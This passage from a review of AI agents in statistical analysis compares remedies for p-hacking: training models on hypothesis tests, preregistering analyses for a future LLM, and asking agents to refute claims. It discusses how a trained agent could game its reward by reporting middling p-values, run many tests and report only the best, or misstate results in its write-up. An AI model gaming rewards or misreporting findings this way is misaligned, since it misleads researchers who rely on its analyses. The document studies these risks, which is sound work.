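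A claim about tumours in general shouldn't depend on one extreme tumour, even though that tumour might be real and outliers don't always make a linear regression wrong. An analyst can make this mistake with a single test, so correcting for multiple tests would not reliably prevent it.

### Whether training reduced false positives

| Model | Easy tasks: right decision | Easy tasks: p-value also close | Hard tasks: right decision | Hard tasks: p-value also close |
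|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, untrained | 61% | 36% | 38% | 13% |
| The same model, trained | 87% | 66% | 63% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, untrained | 79% | 41% | 52% | 24% |
| The same model, trained | 87% | 64% | 66% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93% | 65% | 58% | 31% |

These results are for the benchmark, which uses mostly real data. "Close" means within 0.5 on the z scale. Training clearly helped both models, and most of the gain came from reinforcement. On the easy tasks, the smaller model scored 82% with reinforcement alone, compared with 52% with imitation alone.

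The paper does not separate false positives from missed effects, so the table doesn't show which became rarer. The larger trained model made the wrong decision on about 34 of every 100 hard tasks. If the right answer was "not significant" in 40 of those, the errors could be 34 false positives among the 40, 34 missed effects among the other 60, or any mixture. Unreadable answers also counted as wrong. The untrained 7B model did worse than a coin toss on the hard tasks, which suggests that some of its improvement after training came from giving readable answers.

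Rewarding correct nulls could in principle teach an agent to report "no effect" too readily. An agent that ignored the data and always reported p = 0.5 would earn about 0.69 on an average zero-effect task, because most null p-values are fairly close to 0.5 on the z scale. But it would earn only about 0.07 when the correct p-value was 0.001, and the right test would earn 1 in both cases. The reward also penalises errors of the same size equally, whether the reported p-value is too high or too low. The risk is therefore greatest on tasks the agent can't solve, where a middling p-value is a fairly safe guess.

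The results give some evidence against such a habit. If the trained models had merely reported "no effect" more often, their p-values should have moved further from the key whenever the effect was significant, but far more of their p-values were close to the key. This is not conclusive, since always answering 0.5 would count as close on 62% of exact nulls. A direct test would use the same simulations to generate separate sets of null and signal datasets, then compare the models' results on each set before and after training.

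Each task also contains only one hypothesis, so an agent could pass every task and still run 18 valid tests on the employment trial and report only the best result. *Fisher-R1* leaves tasks that require correcting for multiple tests to future work.

### Fixing the analysis before the model exists

Researchers also use language models to produce data, for example by labelling texts, which creates another way to p-hack. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) considers a researcher who keeps changing the prompt and the model's settings until the labels support a claim. Ordinary preregistration works best when the data don't exist yet. Here the texts and the models are already available, so the researcher can try different prompts and settings first and then register whichever worked.

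Their solution is to make the researcher commit to a model that has not been released:

1. Develop the prompt, settings and statistical test on current models.
2. Register them publicly, with rules for which future models are eligible and which outputs are valid.
3. Run the registered analysis, unchanged, on the first eligible model released afterwards.

The median wait would have been about ten days during the period they studied.

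Thomas and colleagues tested this on two claims that are false by construction. One was that AI had written some of 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. The other was that people ate less on the second of two days, which they tested on 100 pairs of food diaries with no intervention between the days. They combined 20 models with 11 configurations, which varied the wording, the settings and whether the model received one or ten texts at a time. For each combination that supported a false claim, they checked whether the same configuration also supported it with the next model.

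| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| True share | 0% written by AI | 50% lower on day two |
| Share that counted as support for the claim | 3% or more | 53% or more |
| Combinations that supported the claim | 23 | 44 |
| Claim survived on the next model | 6 (26%) | 12 (27%) |
| Claim survived in the preregistered test | 0 of 1 | 1 of 6 |

In one failure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled 13 of the 100 reviews as AI-written when it received them ten at a time, but none when it received them one at a time with the same basic prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled none as AI-written in either case.

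The food-diary result is less impressive because 53% is easy to reach by chance. Tossing a coin for each of 100 pairs would reach it 31% of the time. Of all 184 valid combinations, 24% reached it, so a configuration that had just supported the claim was barely more likely than any other to do so on the next model. Most of these "hacks" were probably small fluctuations. Only two combinations reached 59%, which Thomas and colleagues give as the cut-off for p < 0.05, and neither did so on the next model. On the peer reviews, 12% of valid combinations supported the claim, compared with 26% of those that had just succeeded on an earlier model, so some configurations do seem to carry a bias from one model to the next.

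A strategic researcher can improve the odds that a false claim survives. Up to 40% of the false claims survived when the researcher registered the configuration that had worked best so far, and up to half survived when only one company's models were eligible, although the counts are small. The protocol did not make real effects noticeably harder to detect. Thomas and colleagues resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower in 55% to 95% of pairs, and the next model confirmed these effects about as often as a repeat measurement with the same model did.

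A researcher could also register many configurations privately and publish only the one that worked. Registries can limit this by blocking near-duplicates and making registrations public after a time. Waiting for a better model does not replace a registered plan, because four of the six models released after the preregistration still supported a false claim under at least one configuration.

The protocol's bigger limitation is that it reuses the same texts. If people happened to eat less on the second day in these 100 pairs, a more accurate model would still find that difference. The protocol offers no protection for a table of numbers, where new data are needed because a regression gives the same p-value whichever model runs it.

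### Asking agents to refute the claim

Fa and Culjak also want new data, but they would start by changing the agent's task. In software, they argue, a program that fails its tests is wrong, so each attempt narrows the range of acceptable programs. In data analysis, another regression seldom rules out an explanation and often adds another plausible one. An experiment could rule some out, but an agent with only a dataset can't run one.

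Agents have made it easier both to support a claim and to attack one, so researchers can no longer cite lack of time as an excuse for skipping a check that might ruin a paper. Fa and Culjak propose that every observational claim made with an agent's help come with the best attempt to refute it, including checks for confounding, measurement error and arbitrary choices. Reviewers would receive runnable code and have their own agents try to refute the main result. Readers would treat the claim as a hypothesis until an experiment confirmed it.

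Their experiment, the two opposite analyses of vitamin D and depression, illustrates the problem but doesn't test the remedy. Nobody asked an agent to refute either result. Much of the disagreement also came from the prompts. One agent was told to use the survey's weights and adjust for factors such as income, education and body mass index, and the other was told to ignore the survey design and adjust for little more than age and sex.

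Fa and Culjak cite POPPER, the system introduced in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, as evidence that agents can carry out such tests. POPPER designs a series of tests, converts each p-value into an e-value and multiplies the e-values together. When there is no effect, an e-value averages at most 1, so it reaches 20 at most 5% of the time. One standard conversion is e = 1/(2√p). Two tests with p = 0.01 each give 5, and their product, 25, is enough to report an effect. A test with p = 0.5 would multiply the total by 0.71.

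The agent can stop as soon as the product reaches 20 without pushing the error rate above 5%. This avoids the problem with the agents' own corrections in the employment trial, where the length of the search could depend on the results. But the product must include every test, even the disappointing ones, and each p-value must be valid given the earlier results. Repeated tests on the same rows often don't meet that second condition. POPPER can also misinterpret a sound test. In a case that Fa and Culjak cite, it could mistake a significant association between a genetic variant and a gene's activity in one type of white blood cell for evidence of regulation.

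The main objection is that an agent can produce a refutation on request as easily as a finding. One of the vitamin D agents did this when it reported no association. If each of ten independent checks has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, at least one will miss it 89% of the time (1 − 0.8^10), and an agent told to refute the claim could report that check. Balani and Panda's model likewise cast doubt on a strong effect when asked for brutal criticism.

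Refutation should be defined more strictly, so that a non-significant result counts against a claim only if its confidence interval excludes the claimed effect. By that standard, the second vitamin D analysis did not refute the first.

Attempts to refute a finding using the same data can also be too weak to expose a false one. Suppose an agent searches the outcomes of a null trial and finds one with a z-statistic of 3. A critic then adds control variables that explain 30% of the variation in that outcome. The original and adjusted estimates have a correlation of about 0.84, so the false finding would still be significant about 84% of the time. Chance patterns can persist through many sensible reanalyses, which strengthens Fa and Culjak's case for new experiments.

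### What each remedy needs from the user

| Remedy | What the user needs | Error it addresses | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training for hypothesis tests | A model trained this way | A test that does not suit the data | The best result from many sound tests |
| Registering for the next model | A public plan and a short wait | Prompts and settings chosen for their results | Chance patterns in the texts, and biases that models share |
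| Attempts at refutation | Checks chosen in advance, and ideally new data | Confounding and conclusions that depend on arbitrary choices | Chance patterns that survive reanalysis |

Training requires the least work from the user, who only has to choose the model. But the employment trial's tests were already sound, so better tests would have done little to prevent GPT-6-Luna's false findings. A user with that kind of data would gain more by naming the outcome in advance or withholding some participants' data from the agent for a final test.

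These remedies do less to prevent reports that misstate a correct result. The training reward gives 0.1 for the right decision, which discourages an agent from calling a p-value of 0.78 an effect, as Rewolinski's agent did with the data on affairs. But the reward doesn't cover the wording of the report, so an agent could earn the full reward and still describe an underpowered null as proof that there is no effect.
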